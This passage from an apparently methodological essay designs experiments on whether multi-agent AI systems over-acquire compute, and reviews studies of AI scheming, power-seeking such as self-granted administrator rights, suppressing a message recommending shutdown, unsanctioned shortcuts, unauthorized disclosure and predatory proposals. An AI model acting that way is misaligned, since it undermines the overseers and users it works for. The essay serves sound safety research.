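The last column covers both the decomposition explanation and a model that asks for too much in any role. Goal ablation cannot distinguish between them, so the single-agent baseline is still needed.

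The goal can also leak to agents that aren't supposed to know it. For example, an orchestrator that knows the goal may tell a subagent that the deadline is at risk. Discarding the runs where this happens would bias the comparison, because busy weeks probably produce more of these messages. It is better to filter out the messages in every version of the experiment.

The words "as cheaply as possible" create a subtler problem. They limit what the firm may spend, so an engineer who deletes the whole sentence also deletes a reason for restraint, which alone might raise the excess. Delegation can also separate a goal from its limits. In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 600 ordinary office tasks in which the user reserved some actions for later approval. When a supervising agent delegated the work, the goal generally survived but the restriction was sometimes lost, and more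 than seven in ten of these losses happened at the first handoff. The engineer should therefore put the cost limit in every agent's instructions and vary only the aim.

### Deleting the goal, replacing it, or making the resource useless

Deleting the goal is the simplest change, but agents can often guess what is missing. Refund requests, a queue and timestamps make the support firm's purpose fairly obvious. In the *SysAdmin* experiments by Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could see the names of upcoming tasks. It sometimes inferred the objective from a name such as "analyze-access-logs" and started the task before receiving its instructions. Researchers can check for this kind of guessing by asking a copy of each agent, after the run, what it thinks the firm is trying to achieve. If copies that never received the goal guess it correctly, then finding the same rate of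 excess after deleting the goal is little evidence against planning.

A missing goal can also make agents worse at their work. *AOrchestra* (2026) describes a system whose orchestrator creates subagents as needed, and tests the effect of varying only the background information given with each subagent's instruction. On 50 questions from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, the system answered 86 percent correctly with no background, 84 percent with the orchestrator's entire history, and 96 percent with selected background. The selected background led by only five or six questions, so the differences are uncertain, but they suggest that too much information can hurt as well as too little.

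Lower competence could raise or lower the excess, and it is hard to predict which. A confused agent might never find the form for requesting compute, or it might flounder and try things the task does not require. Azarm and colleagues found that their automated judge flagged power-seeking in 8.7 percent of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, but in only 1.0 percent of those that took five or fewer. The engineer should check that all four versions close about as many tickets, and should give every agent the practical facts it needs, such as opening hours and refund rules.

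Replacing the goal avoids some of these problems. For example, experimenters could tell the orchestrator that the aim is to give the most accurate answers, with no deadline. The orchestrator would then have as much information as before and wouldn't have to guess the goal. But if the rate of excess didn't change, the result would be ambiguous. Planning may have played no part in the excess, or the orchestrator may have worked out that compute also helps with accuracy, as instrumental convergence would predict.

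The third option keeps the goal the same but makes the resource useless for achieving it. Suppose the support software has a fixed maximum speed, so that compute above 100 units changes nothing, and every agent's instructions include this fact. The agents can still request 150 units, and the approval system still grants them. An agent that requested extra compute because it expected this to help with the deadline now has no reason to request more than 100 units. A model that has learned from its training text or past rewards to associate more compute with doing well will probably keep asking.

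This is the most precise test of planning because it changes only the link between the resource and the goal, which is what the planning explanation is about. The agents know as much as before, and the work is no harder. The test works only if they believe that the extra compute is useless, which the engineer can again check by asking copies of them. A positive result could also come from past training. If training rewarded requests only when they helped, the model may have learned to ask only when compute is useful, without working anything out during the week.

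The speed limit also makes compute useless for the subagents' own queues, so it cannot distinguish planning for the whole goal from planning for a local target. A small variation can distinguish the two. Suppose the shop holds all replies until six in the evening, and 100 units of compute are enough to clear the queues by four. Extra compute still speeds up each queue, but no customer gets an answer sooner. The engineer tells only the orchestrator about the six o'clock release. If the excess disappears, the orchestrator's planning for the deadline was causing it. If the excess persists here but disappears under the speed limit, the subagents were probably protecting their own queues, which fits the decomposition explanation.

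### What experiments on groups have varied

Some group experiments include parts of this design. *AgentWorld* (2026), a benchmark of long collaborative tasks, has a condition in which the agents cannot communicate and each carries out its part of a plan written by people. Such a plan would be a useful control for the orchestrator's division of work, but the benchmark measures task success. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) concerns whether worker agents know that an orchestrator exists, which is different from knowing its goal.

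Shared information affected the outcome of a simulation described in Strange Loop Canon's blog post *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*. Five agents handled operations, finance, customer success, engineering and risk at a service company during an outage at a medical customer. Each could see and edit different parts of the company's records. The finance agent wrote about the timing of a release without mentioning the decision to hold an approval, the engineering agent shortened this account further, and the operations agent changed the job's status to monitoring. As a result, the billing system showed the service guarantee's clock as stopped, although the outage had lasted long enough to require a credit and a review. All five agents received the decisive evidence in round 5, but none corrected the record. A single agent given the same scenario and random seeds did not make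 the error.

In some earlier attempts, every role could read the same lasting memo, and the company then "behaved like a group editing one note". This suggests that how information spreads among agents can matter more than the character of any one of them. The evidence is thin, though, because the author abandoned these setups and the post gives no rates for them. The memo also carried facts about the incident, so these attempts do not test the effect of knowing the goal. The outcome was a false record, with no count of resources.

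The author also settled on the final scenario after discarding several in which the agents behaved well, including some whose prompts told them to read carefully. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) calls the general problem circular analysis. If researchers adjust a setting until bad behavior appears and then change one feature, the behavior will tend to become rarer even if that feature has no effect, because part of the original result was luck. This could explain some of the contrast with the single agent, and the fact that the single agent saw the whole job could explain more of it.

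The support firm's engineer could make the same mistake by tuning the tickets until the usual firm has an excess in 40 percent of weeks and then hiding the goal. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by tuning their environments on randomly chosen combinations of conditions. The engineer could do the same, or simply rerun the usual firm on new weeks.

### How single agents respond to a goal

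Adding a goal to a single agent's instructions can greatly change its behavior. In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) built 400 scenarios in which an agent has an ordinary task it can complete without misconduct. They measured scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of a goal that conflicts with what the user wants. The models schemed in 22 to 32 percent of runs when the instructions contained no long-term goal, pressure or hints, and in 74 to 81 percent when they were given a long-term goal. Pressure, such as a threat of replacement, added only 2 to 8.5 percentage points when there was no long-term goal.

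This is weaker support for planning than it looks, because the goals that the researchers supplied were already instrumental. In one example, they told an AI auditor that its long-term goal was to establish persistent access and make others depend on it, so that it would stay in use. An agent that then secures access is following its instructions. In the support firm, the question is whether an agent that knows only about a deadline would decide by itself that it needs access.

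The benchmark also has a selection problem. Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one model schemed in it when the instructions contained both a goal and a hint, so removing either would probably have lowered the rate anyway. They also checked their automated judge against human labels and report 100 percent recall, with accuracy and precision both at 83.03 percent. Those figures are consistent only if the judge flagged every run in the sample as scheming, so the check does not show how well it recognizes innocent behavior. Some of the cases behind the 22 to 32 percent, which the researchers attribute to agents inferring strategies from their role, task and tools, may therefore be false alarms.

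Järviniemi and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found a smaller effect in a more careful design. They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 environments, varying 12 features of each situation independently. They counted unsanctioned behavior, such as an assistant suppressing a message that recommended discontinuing the assistant. Some versions gave the model an explicit goal, such as "global coordination", which is closer to a final goal than anything in the *SchemeArena* example. According to UK AISI's summary of the study, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, stating a goal raised the rate of unsanctioned behavior by a factor of roughly 1.5. A conflict between the model's goal and the humans' goals had a similar effect. When either feature had a clear effect in a particular model and environment, it raised the rate 92 percent of the time.

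One of the 12 features, whether the unsanctioned action would achieve its purpose, had only small effects. The researchers take this as some evidence that consequences do not drive the behavior very strongly, which counts against the planning explanation. They caution that they do not know whether the models understood that the action would fail, and that the text gave only subtle cues about this, while it often discussed threats and goal conflicts over several paragraphs.

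### Permitted shortcuts with and without a use

*Instrumental Choices*, the benchmark of office-like tasks with tempting shortcuts, comes closest to the useless-resource test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran each of the ten models three times on all seven tasks, which makes 210 runs for each of the eight conditions. The counts below follow from the total and the differences they report:

| Condition | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut |
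|---|---|
| Forbidden, official route open (baseline) | 4 of 210 |
| As baseline, with the agent under observation | 6 |
| As baseline, with a vague policy | 14 |
| As baseline, with critical stakes | 4 |
| As baseline, with critical stakes and existential framing | 3 |
| Permitted and useful | 17 |
| Permitted but useless | 1 |
| Forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

The most important comparison is between the two permitted conditions, where the shortcut count fell from 17 to 1. A model that takes any shortcut the rules allow should have taken it about as often in both. Critical stakes made no difference, so the behavior seems to depend more on what the shortcut achieves than on how urgent the task sounds. The traces also support this interpretation. In 78 of the 83 cases where an audit confirmed a task-directed shortcut, the agent linked the shortcut to the task in its ordinary messages.

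Seventeen cases are still few, and they provide less information than 17 unrelated cases would because all the runs share the same seven tasks and ten models. Only some of the tasks involve acquiring a resource. Others involve overriding a maintenance pause or leaving hidden notes for a later session. The benchmark varied how useful the shortcut was, but the agents knew their task in every condition. Each agent also worked alone and had the whole job, so the result cannot show whether it was planning for the overall goal or for a part of it.

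Usefulness mattered a lot here and little in the AISI study, perhaps because the agents in *Instrumental Choices* could find out from files and tools whether the shortcut would help. Another possible explanation is that usefulness has more influence over actions that the rules permit, because a prohibition gives the agent a separate reason to refrain. If so, *Instrumental Choices* would be the better guide to the support firm, whose approval system grants most requests. Neither study tested these explanations.

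### Measuring excess directly

*SysAdmin* uses a measure closer to the one used for the support firm. Azarm and colleagues defined the minimum access and resources that each task required and looked for anything beyond that minimum. Their agents worked as administrators of a Linux computer, doing ten tasks in a row. For example, if an agent had to create a read-only account for an auditor, the judge would flag the agent for also giving itself permanent administrator rights.

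Seven models each completed ten such runs under four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks. The language-model judge flagged power-seeking in 51 of them, or 1.82 percent, and human reviewers agreed in 40 of those cases. After correction, the rates ranged from 0 for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers attribute part of Gemini's rate to hallucination, such as its tendency to start tasks that nobody had assigned.

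A low rate could mean that the agents behaved well or that the judge missed power-seeking. To check, the researchers ran a positive control, a test in which the behavior should certainly appear. They told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges, expand its role and persist despite termination signals. The judge flagged all 40 runs. It can therefore recognize blatant power-seeking, but the test doesn't show whether it catches subtler cases, such as a subagent asking for 15 spare units. The researchers also told the judge not to flag unnecessary use of administrator commands where this is standard practice.

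The two rates also have different denominators, because 1.82 percent is a share of tasks and each run contains ten tasks. If the 51 flagged tasks all fell in different runs, 18 percent of the 280 runs would have contained one. The rate per run is the relevant one for the support firm, because the outcome there is the firm's state at the end of a week.

The four conditions of *SysAdmin* combined a threat to terminate the agent for poor results with a warning that someone would review its shortcuts. None changed what the agent knew about its task or made extra access useless, so the low rate is not direct evidence about planning. The study does include a stated minimum for each task and a positive control, and a goal ablation on the support firm would need both. For the positive control, the engineer could instruct one agent to hoard compute and confirm that the count of excesses rises.

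### A factorial experiment on the support firm

A factorial experiment varies several components and tests them in combination. The engineer could vary whether the orchestrator knows the goal, whether it sends its usual assignments or a neutral plan that a person wrote in advance, and whether the agents see approving messages during the week or neutral ones in their place. The neutral plan covers the same tickets but sets one budget for the whole firm and does not tell anyone to keep a queue from stalling.

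Suppose the engineer runs 150 simulated weeks in each of four conditions. The rates are invented, and they replace the figures used in earlier examples:

| Condition | Weeks with an excess | Change from baseline (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40% | – |
| Goal hidden from the orchestrator | 38% | −2 points (−13 to +9) |
| Neutral fixed plan | 12% | −28 points (−37 to −19) |
| Feedback withheld | 35% | −5 points (−16 to +6) |

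The pattern favors the decomposition explanation, since changing the plan removes most of the excess and hiding the goal removes almost none. But the hidden-goal condition reuses the usual assignments, so any margins the orchestrator planned into them still contribute to the 38 percent excess. To measure their effect, the engineer needs another condition in which an orchestrator that never had the goal writes the assignments. If the excess stays near 40 percent, the way the orchestrator splits work is enough to explain it. If it drops to around 12 percent, most of the excess came from margins the orchestrator planned into the assignments.

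The remaining 12 percent could come from the shared model, and the useless-resource test would help check this. If the neutral-plan firm still acquires compute that cannot help anyone, the most likely cause is a tendency of the model. Feedback from past training also remains, because the engineer removed only the current week's messages.

The intervals show how little 150 weeks reveal about small effects. The usual formula for the number of runs per condition is

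n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. For 40 and 25 percent, this is 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.1875) / 0.0225, or about 149 runs. Telling 40 percent from 12 takes only about 35. Telling it from 35 takes nearly 1,500, and from 38 more than 9,000. So the engineer cannot report that planning during the week has no effect, only that hiding the goal probably lowers the rate by no more than 13 points.

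These four conditions change one component at a time, so the engineer cannot use them to detect an interaction, in which the effect of one change depends on another. Three components with two settings each make eight combinations. Suppose the engineer adds a condition that both hides the goal and withholds feedback. If the two effects added up, the rate would be 40 − 2 − 5 = 33 percent. A rate of 15 percent would mean that either the goal or the feedback can produce most of the excess when the other is missing, as with the backup causes in the bad week.

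In *Workerville*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) report a real interaction, though with different components and a different outcome. They exposed an agent to a user who pressed it to skip checks, to other agents that encouraged shortcuts, and to stored memories that recorded resentment or precedents for acting first. Across 210 tasks and six models, the agent disclosed information without permission in 16.5 percent of runs with none of these influences, 60.1 percent with two, and 50.3 percent with all three. Testing each influence alone could not have revealed the drop between two influences and three.

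Noise is also easy to mistake for an interaction. In *SysAdmin*, the judge flagged 14 of 700 tasks in the baseline, 7 with the termination threat, 15 with the warning about shortcuts, and 15 with both. If the two effects simply added, the last count would be 8. With counts this small, a difference of 7 is about what one should expect from chance alone. In a balanced factorial experiment, detecting an interaction takes about four times as many runs as detecting a main effect of the same size. Every run counts toward each main effect, so with 38 runs in each of the eight combinations, 304 in total, every comparison between a component's two settings has 152 runs on each side.

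The changes might also affect whether agents suspect a test. An orchestrator that has no goal, or that reads a pointed remark about useless compute, may find its situation odd and act more carefully than usual. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of suspicion in only 11 of 1,680 transcripts. Järviniemi and colleagues found high rates in Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, and adding a goal conflict or a threat changed the odds of suspicion by up to a factor of two. A constant level of suspicion would do limited harm to the comparison, but a difference between conditions could produce a false effect. The engineer should therefore record the level in each condition, though a model may suspect a test without writing that it does.

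### Repeating the experiment with other goals

Even a clear effect of hiding the goal would be evidence about only that goal. To test instrumental convergence, the engineer has to repeat the comparison between useful and useless compute under other final goals. If agents request excess compute because they plan to use it toward their goals, the engineer should see an excess under most goals for which compute is useful, and little or no excess where it is useless. A general habit of over-requesting would produce an excess even when the goal is to cut processing costs, which extra compute would raise.

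*SchemeArena* varied its long-term goals, but it cannot test for convergence. Ruan and colleagues drew the goals from a list of power-seeking motives, including self-preservation and influence over others, so the experiment assumes the power-seeking that such a test has to check for.

The choice of goals matters as much as the number of runs. Someone who picks three goals that obviously need computing power will find convergence whether or not it is common. It would be better to have people who do not know the hypothesis write a long list of tasks, then draw goals from it at random. The number of goals matters too, because a thousand runs under each of three goals would give precise rates for those three but very little information about goals in general. Tarsney avoids this problem in theory by drawing an agent's utilities at random, but an engineer can sample only from goals that someone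 might give the firm, so the result would apply only to those.

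## Experiments that compare single agents, central control and peer networks

Hiding the goal from the support firm's orchestrator doesn't change the firm's structure. Most experiments on groups of agents are cruder because they replace one structure with another, such as a single agent with a team, and compare the results. This swap can alter several possible sources of an excess at once, so the results need careful interpretation.

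### Four arrangements and what each explanation predicts

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compare four ways of connecting a group of agents:

- Independent agents exchange no messages, and a final step joins their outputs together.
- In a centralized group, every message passes between an orchestrator and a subagent.
- In a decentralized group, every agent can message every other, and none is in charge.
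- A hybrid group has an orchestrator and also some direct links between subagents.

*Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) uses nearly the same terms and describes the hybrid type as central planning combined with local autonomy. The support firm is centralized, but it would become hybrid if its three subagents could message one another.

The four arrangements differ in whether there is an orchestrator and whether peers can talk. Going from one agent to several is a third change an engineer can make to the support firm. The predictions below are for how often the firm ends with an excess. They assume that only a lone agent or an orchestrator knows the overall goal.

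| Change | Planning | Decomposition | Feedback during the week | Shared model asks for too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split one agent's job among independent agents | Falls | Rises if each agent keeps its own margin | Little change | Rises, since more agents ask |
| Add an orchestrator | Rises | Depends on the assignments it writes | Rises if it praises requests | Little change |
| Add links between peers | Little change unless the goal spreads | Falls if agents pool their margins | Rises if agents share news of approvals | Little change |

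A rise after the first change could come from decomposition or from a model that over-requests. A rise after the second could come from the orchestrator's planning, its assignments or its praise. Comparing architectures can therefore narrow the list of sources but rarely leaves only one.

### The AI Organizations study

Shen and colleagues, at Anthropic, compared single agents with groups on ethics as well as business success. In ten of their 12 tasks, a simulated client asks a consulting firm for a proposal, such as one to increase a regional bank's lending profits. Each request is based on a real enforcement action by a US federal agency. Managers, specialists and interns email one another, and a communication director writes the proposal. The other two tasks are for a software team, in which a project manager splits the job into tickets and coding agents approve one another's work. One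 task is to build a news recommender from data in which false articles tend to attract more views. The other is to write a policy for treating possible sepsis in intensive care, where treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one. The consulting firm and the software team are both closest to the hybrid arrangement.

Seven language models graded each proposal from 1 to 7, once on business value and once on ethics, using a rubric adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. The software scores came from running the code. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers gave the single consultant a list of the firm's roles and told it to simulate the team's deliberations.

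With Claude Opus 4.1, the difference was especially large in the bank task. On a scale from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics, while the organization scored 0.8 on business and 0.35 on ethics. The single agent refused to target the bank's most profitable customers, calling this predatory, and proposed programs to improve customers' finances. The organization proposed finding customers in low-income zip codes, steering them into repeated refinancing, and preparing paperwork to defend the strategy to regulators.

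Across the ten consulting tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on the seven-point ethics scale. Single agents refuse more often, and refusals receive almost perfect ethics scores. Excluding refusals reduces the gap to 2.27 points, so they account for only about 22 percent of the original gap.

The refusals also show how a group can differ from its members even without a clever division of labor. When some agents in an organization refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. If each agent refuses 60 percent of the time, independently of the others, a group of five that needs only one willing agent would stop in 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent, of runs. Copies of one model would probably make the same choice more often than independent agents, but a refusal that would end a single agent's run might still leave the rest of a group to continue.

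The researchers also had people rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which system wrote them. They asked raters to judge what a proposal would do if a company followed it, so cautious wording earned no credit. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave single agents an average of 0.72 and organizations 0.38, while the language models gave them 0.85 and 0.42. The gap is therefore not just a result of bias in the automated graders. But only one crowdworker rated each proposal, so the study does not measure how much people would disagree, and the correlation between human and automated scores was moderate, at 0.57.

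The researchers sampled 90 consulting organizations with 3 to 16 agents to test whether structure mattered. Some were hierarchical, some flat, some built around a hub and some randomly connected, and the share of specialists also varied. These features had little effect, though hierarchies and hubs scored slightly lower on both business and ethics. The share of agents instructed to ignore ethics, which the researchers deliberately varied, mattered more. In the software tasks, teams of two, four and eight agents all scored about 0.75 to 0.85 on ethics, compared with about 0.95 for a single agent.

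The choice of model mattered much more. The researchers separately estimated how much upgrading to the newer Opus 4.5 raised ethics scores overall and how much it narrowed the ethics gap between organizations and single agents. In consulting, nearly all of the change was in the gap, which almost closed, and the organizations' business advantage also shrank, from 0.550 to 0.062. In the news task, single agents and organizations both improved by 0.213 on ethics, so the gap persisted.

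Claude Sonnet 4 had gaps similar to those of Opus 4.1, but OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics in both conditions. GPT-5-mini's agents often failed to send emails in the right format, so its organizations were a poor test. Grading the GPT models against OpenAI's published specification showed gaps in only some scenarios.

### Did dividing the work cause the ethics gap?

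Based on transcripts, Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to decomposition and failed coordination. One news recommender shows both the appeal and the limits of this evidence. The agents' documentation listed minimizing misinformation as a goal, but their ranking code put articles with high misinformation scores first. As a result, 88 percent of the top 50 articles were false, compared with 20 percent for a single agent. The researchers report that different agents wrote the documentation and the code, and that neither could see the other's work.

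The division of work clearly could have caused this. But the agent may instead have misunderstood what the score was for, since the same code would be sensible in a tool that queues suspect articles for human review. A single agent can make the same kind of mistake. To find out how much the division contributed, the researchers would have needed to vary it while keeping the model and task the same.

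The sample of 90 organizations comes closest to doing this, and it gives the decomposition explanation little support. If narrow roles make agents drop ethical limits, organizations with more specialists should score lower on ethics. In their summary of the study, Shen and colleagues say that the effects of structure were limited to the share of agents with the bad instructions. The explanation might still be right if a small amount of specialization is enough to cause all the harm, which would also fit the similar scores of small and large software teams. But every organization in the sample divided the work in some way, so the study had no undivided group for comparison.

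The Opus 4.5 results suggest that dividing the work is not enough by itself to produce a large gap, since organizations with similar structures had a large gap with one model and almost none with another. The division of work and the choice of model may both be necessary, as the goal and the missing return rule were in the first simple version of the support firm.

The following conditions would help to separate the possibilities:

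| Open question | Condition to add |
|---|---|
| Does the gap need several agents, or only a divided job? | One agent does all the subtasks in turn, seeing only the assignment for each |
| Do groups have a gap when they don't divide the job? | Several agents each work on the whole proposal and discuss it |
| Does losing the ethical limits matter? | The usual division, with the limits written into every assignment |
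| Do ignored objections matter? | Any agent can halt the proposal until the others answer its objection |
| Do extra attempts matter? | A single agent writes as many drafts as the group, and the same procedure selects one |
| Does the result extend to resources? | Agents can request budgets and permissions, and researchers count what they hold at the end |

The last condition is essential for the support firm because an organization could write an admirable proposal while holding far more compute than it needed, or write a predatory one on a tiny budget.

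A follow-up, *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), tested remedies. The most reliable was to appoint one agent as safety lead and have a central coordinator write safety requirements for the whole system, which brought groups back to roughly the behavior of single agents. Shen and colleagues had found that adding review alone did not eliminate the difference between groups and single agents, so the written requirements may be important. That would fit the idea that limits get lost when tasks are assigned. But the remedy also adds a safety lead, and it might work by compensating for some other cause.

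*Delegated Misalignment* (2026) tests groups of two agents. A principal receives a harmful request and delegates work to a subordinate, which sees only the delegated instruction. Across six models, agents that refused such requests when alone did not reliably stay safe in this structure. The researchers attribute part of the failure to diffusion of responsibility, but delegation also hides the original request from the subordinate. Showing the subordinate the original request would help separate these two effects. In the support firm, the equivalent test would be to show each subagent the firm's total budget before it asks for more.

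### How errors spread under each arrangement

Kim and colleagues varied how agents were arranged more systematically than the AI Organizations study did, but they measured only performance. They tested single agents and the four kinds of group on six benchmarks, including financial analysis, web browsing and software repair, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The full study covers 260 configurations, up from 180 in an earlier version that Kim and Liu (2026) summarized for Google in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*.

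| Average result | Single | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 46.6% | 37.0% | 46.3% | 47.7% | 45.2% |
| Turns | 7.2 | 11.4 | 27.7 | 26.1 | 44.3 |
| Trace-level error amplification | 1.0 | 17.2 | 4.4 | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Omitted context | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 8.3% | 11.2% | not given |
| Coordination failures | none | 0% | 1.8% | 3.2% | 12.4% |

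The figure of 17.2 estimates how much extra work errors create as they spread, based on the tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) in the traces. It does not mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often. Kim and colleagues report that groups fail at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of single agents. The average success rates in the table imply even lower ratios of 1.18 for independent agents and 0.98 to 1.03 for the other groups. The trace-level measure did not significantly predict success once the researchers accounted for other features of the groups.

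The arrangements differ in whether they have an orchestrator and whether agents talk to each other, so the success rates can be read as a small factorial experiment. Adding an orchestrator raises success by 9.3 percentage points when agents are independent, but lowers it by 2.5 points when they already talk to each other. Adding peer links raises success by 10.7 points without an orchestrator and lowers it by 1.1 points with one. Either kind of contact alone seems to be enough to recover what independent agents lose, as with the backup causes in the support firm.

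These averages hide large differences between tasks. Centralized groups beat single agents by 81 percent on financial analysis, where agents could study filings, news and operations separately. In a Minecraft planning task, where each step depends on the last, every group did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 percent. One centralized group used three agents to research a recipe, check the inventory and craft an item, a job a single agent finished in three turns. So an architecture that causes an excess in the support firm might cause none in a firm that does different work.

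The figures for omitted context seem to conflict with the AI Organizations study. Kim and colleagues found that agents under an orchestrator left out needed information less often than single agents, which they attribute to the orchestrator checking and combining the results. Shen and colleagues found that management lost ethical limits. Both could be true if an orchestrator mostly catches omissions that would make the task fail. A missing revenue figure ruins a financial analysis, but a missing ethical limit may even improve a business proposal. If so, an orchestrator that checks replies to customers would not notice that three subagents each hold 15 spare units, because the replies would be correct.

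### Orchestrators that workers cannot see

Centralized groups can also differ in what the workers know about the orchestrator. In *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, Hiroki Fukui ran 365 simulations with groups of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents. Some groups had a visible leader who shared summaries under its own name. Others had a hidden orchestrator whose messages reached the workers as updates to team policy, and the rest had neither.

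In one set of runs, the agents lived together under a coercive automated system that eventually demanded they expel someone into the cold. Fukui gave groups a "dissociation" score, which rose with the share of actions that were private monologue and with words of protection, and fell with sexual words. When the agents had detailed ethical instructions, groups with a hidden orchestrator scored almost one standard deviation higher than groups with a visible leader. Private monologue made up 44 percent of actions by hidden orchestrators, 22 percent by visible leaders, 11 percent by workers under a hidden orchestrator, and 6 percent by members of groups without a leader.

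The orchestrators' instructions offer a simple explanation for their result. They included the sentence "Your statements are not directly visible to members", which gave the orchestrators little reason to speak publicly. The workers received no such instruction, so their smaller increase is more interesting, but Fukui did not plan that comparison in advance. The scores also rest on keyword lists that nobody has checked against human judgments.

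Task output hardly changed. In a separate code review, every group found at least one of three planted errors in all 125 runs. The scoring was lenient, since it also recorded relevant keywords in all 60 reviews of documents without planted errors. Words tied to the two technical errors were much rarer in those reviews, however. With success rates this close to 100 percent, the test could show little difference between groups, and the study did not measure resources.

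Fukui's comparison is mainly useful to the support firm as a design. An engineer could keep the orchestrator and its assignments the same and change only whether the subagents know who wrote the assignments. Subagents might ask for less if they knew that an orchestrator was managing a shared reserve. Fukui changed more than this, also telling the orchestrator that it was hidden and giving its messages the authority of official policy.

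### What else changes with the architecture

Changing the architecture changes how many turns the agents take. Suppose that in every architecture, each turn carries a 1 percent chance that an agent asks for something it doesn't need. At roughly the average numbers of turns that Kim and colleagues recorded, 7 percent of single-agent runs would include such a request, compared with 25 percent of centralized runs and 36 percent of hybrid ones. The architecture would seem to make agents more acquisitive, even though they were equally likely to make such a request on any turn. The engineer should therefore report requests per turn as well as the share of weeks that end with an excess.

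Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, examines the same problem in studies of accuracy. He lists six resources that a comparison might match: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent attempts, and calls to outside tools. Attempts can matter a great deal. In data from Choi and colleagues, single agents averaged 67.0 percent accuracy and groups that debated for two rounds averaged 71.5 percent. But choosing the most common of five single-agent answers gave 74.7 percent, so the apparent benefit of debate disappeared when the single agent also had several attempts.

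Counting the agents is not enough to match their budgets, because each agent also has to read what the others wrote. If K agents debate for T rounds and read one another's latest answers, the same number of tokens would pay for

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

single-agent samples, where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one sample. For five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, this comes to 20 samples, so a vote among five would be a much cheaper baseline.

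Matching one resource can leave others unequal. Kim and colleagues matched reasoning tokens at about 4,800 per trial, but single agents achieved five times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as hybrid groups, with almost the same success rate, so total token use must have differed. Matching a group's total to a single agent's also reduces each group member's share. If four agents split 4,800 tokens equally, each has 1,200, and an agent with less room to reason may be less likely to consider the firm's costs.

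Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule for comparing accuracy does not require exactly matched resources. A group shows a benefit from coordination over a particular baseline only if it beats one that had at least as many resources. A baseline that does equally well with no more resources is enough to rule out that benefit. The rule works because extra resources, used well, should not reduce the best achievable accuracy. It does not carry over to an excess of instrumental behavior, because more reasoning might help an agent find reasons to request compute or lead it to consider that compute is expensive. It would be better to run the single agent at several budgets and check whether the group's rate of instrumental behavior falls outside the full range of the single agent's rates.

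Matching budgets is also harder at the support firm because compute is the very resource the agents might acquire. A strict cap would make the comparison fair, but it would also prevent the agents from acquiring any excess. One solution is to give each arrangement the same starting budget, let agents request more, and record every approval but deliver the extra units only after the week ends. The agents might notice the delay, so the engineer should use the same delay in every arrangement.

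Matching the systems cannot remove the difference between them when only one can ignore a refusal. Extra attempts also do not explain every gap in results. In the bank task, Shen and colleagues found almost no overlap between the proposals of single agents and those of organizations, so more drafts from the single agent would probably not have closed the gap. The two sets overlapped considerably in the sepsis task, so extra attempts could explain more of the gap there.

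The amount of text in front of an agent changes too. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use a standard result from information theory. If Y is the correct answer, C is everything the single agent can see, and M is a message written from C, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. An assignment written by the support firm's orchestrator can't reveal more about the cost limit than the material it came from, and it may reveal less. The inequality assumes an ideal reader, however. Real models use long texts imperfectly, and a lone agent that has read hundreds of tickets might overlook a cost limit that a subagent would notice in a short assignment.

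Tran and Kiela tested single agents and five kinds of multi-agent groups on questions that require several facts, giving them equal reasoning budgets. The single agents were the best or statistically tied with the best at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning. However, systems with equal budgets did not always use the same number of tokens. With Google's Gemini 2.5 models, the visible reasoning of single agents leveled off well below the budget, so the engineer should measure how many tokens each system actually uses.

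Their main comparison used a group whose agents work through the steps of a question one after another. The support firm could use a similar control, in which one agent does the refund, fault and complaint assignments in turn and the software clears the agent's memory between them. This would keep the divided job and short contexts but remove simultaneous queues and messages between agents. If this single agent asked for three separate margins, the division of work would be a likely source.

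### Planning without an orchestrator

The architecture also determines which agents are given the goal. A single agent normally receives all of it. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a working system for turning mathematics into computer-checkable proofs, in which subagents cannot see the orchestrator's conversation and act only on the instructions, notes and files it gives them. In a peer network, every agent often receives the whole task. Replacing an orchestrator with four peers can therefore increase the number of agents able to plan for the whole goal from one to four.

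Suppose the support firm has an excess in 30 percent of weeks with its orchestrator and in 28 percent as a decentralized group. Planning could still contribute to the excess in both setups, despite the similar rates. If every peer knows the one-day deadline, the refund agent might predict a surge and ask for 50 extra units, just as the orchestrator did. The other agents wouldn't need to plan or even know about the request.

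A goal ablation on the peer network itself, removing the deadline for every agent, would test this. If the rate then fell from 28 to 8 percent, planning by the peers would be the likely explanation.

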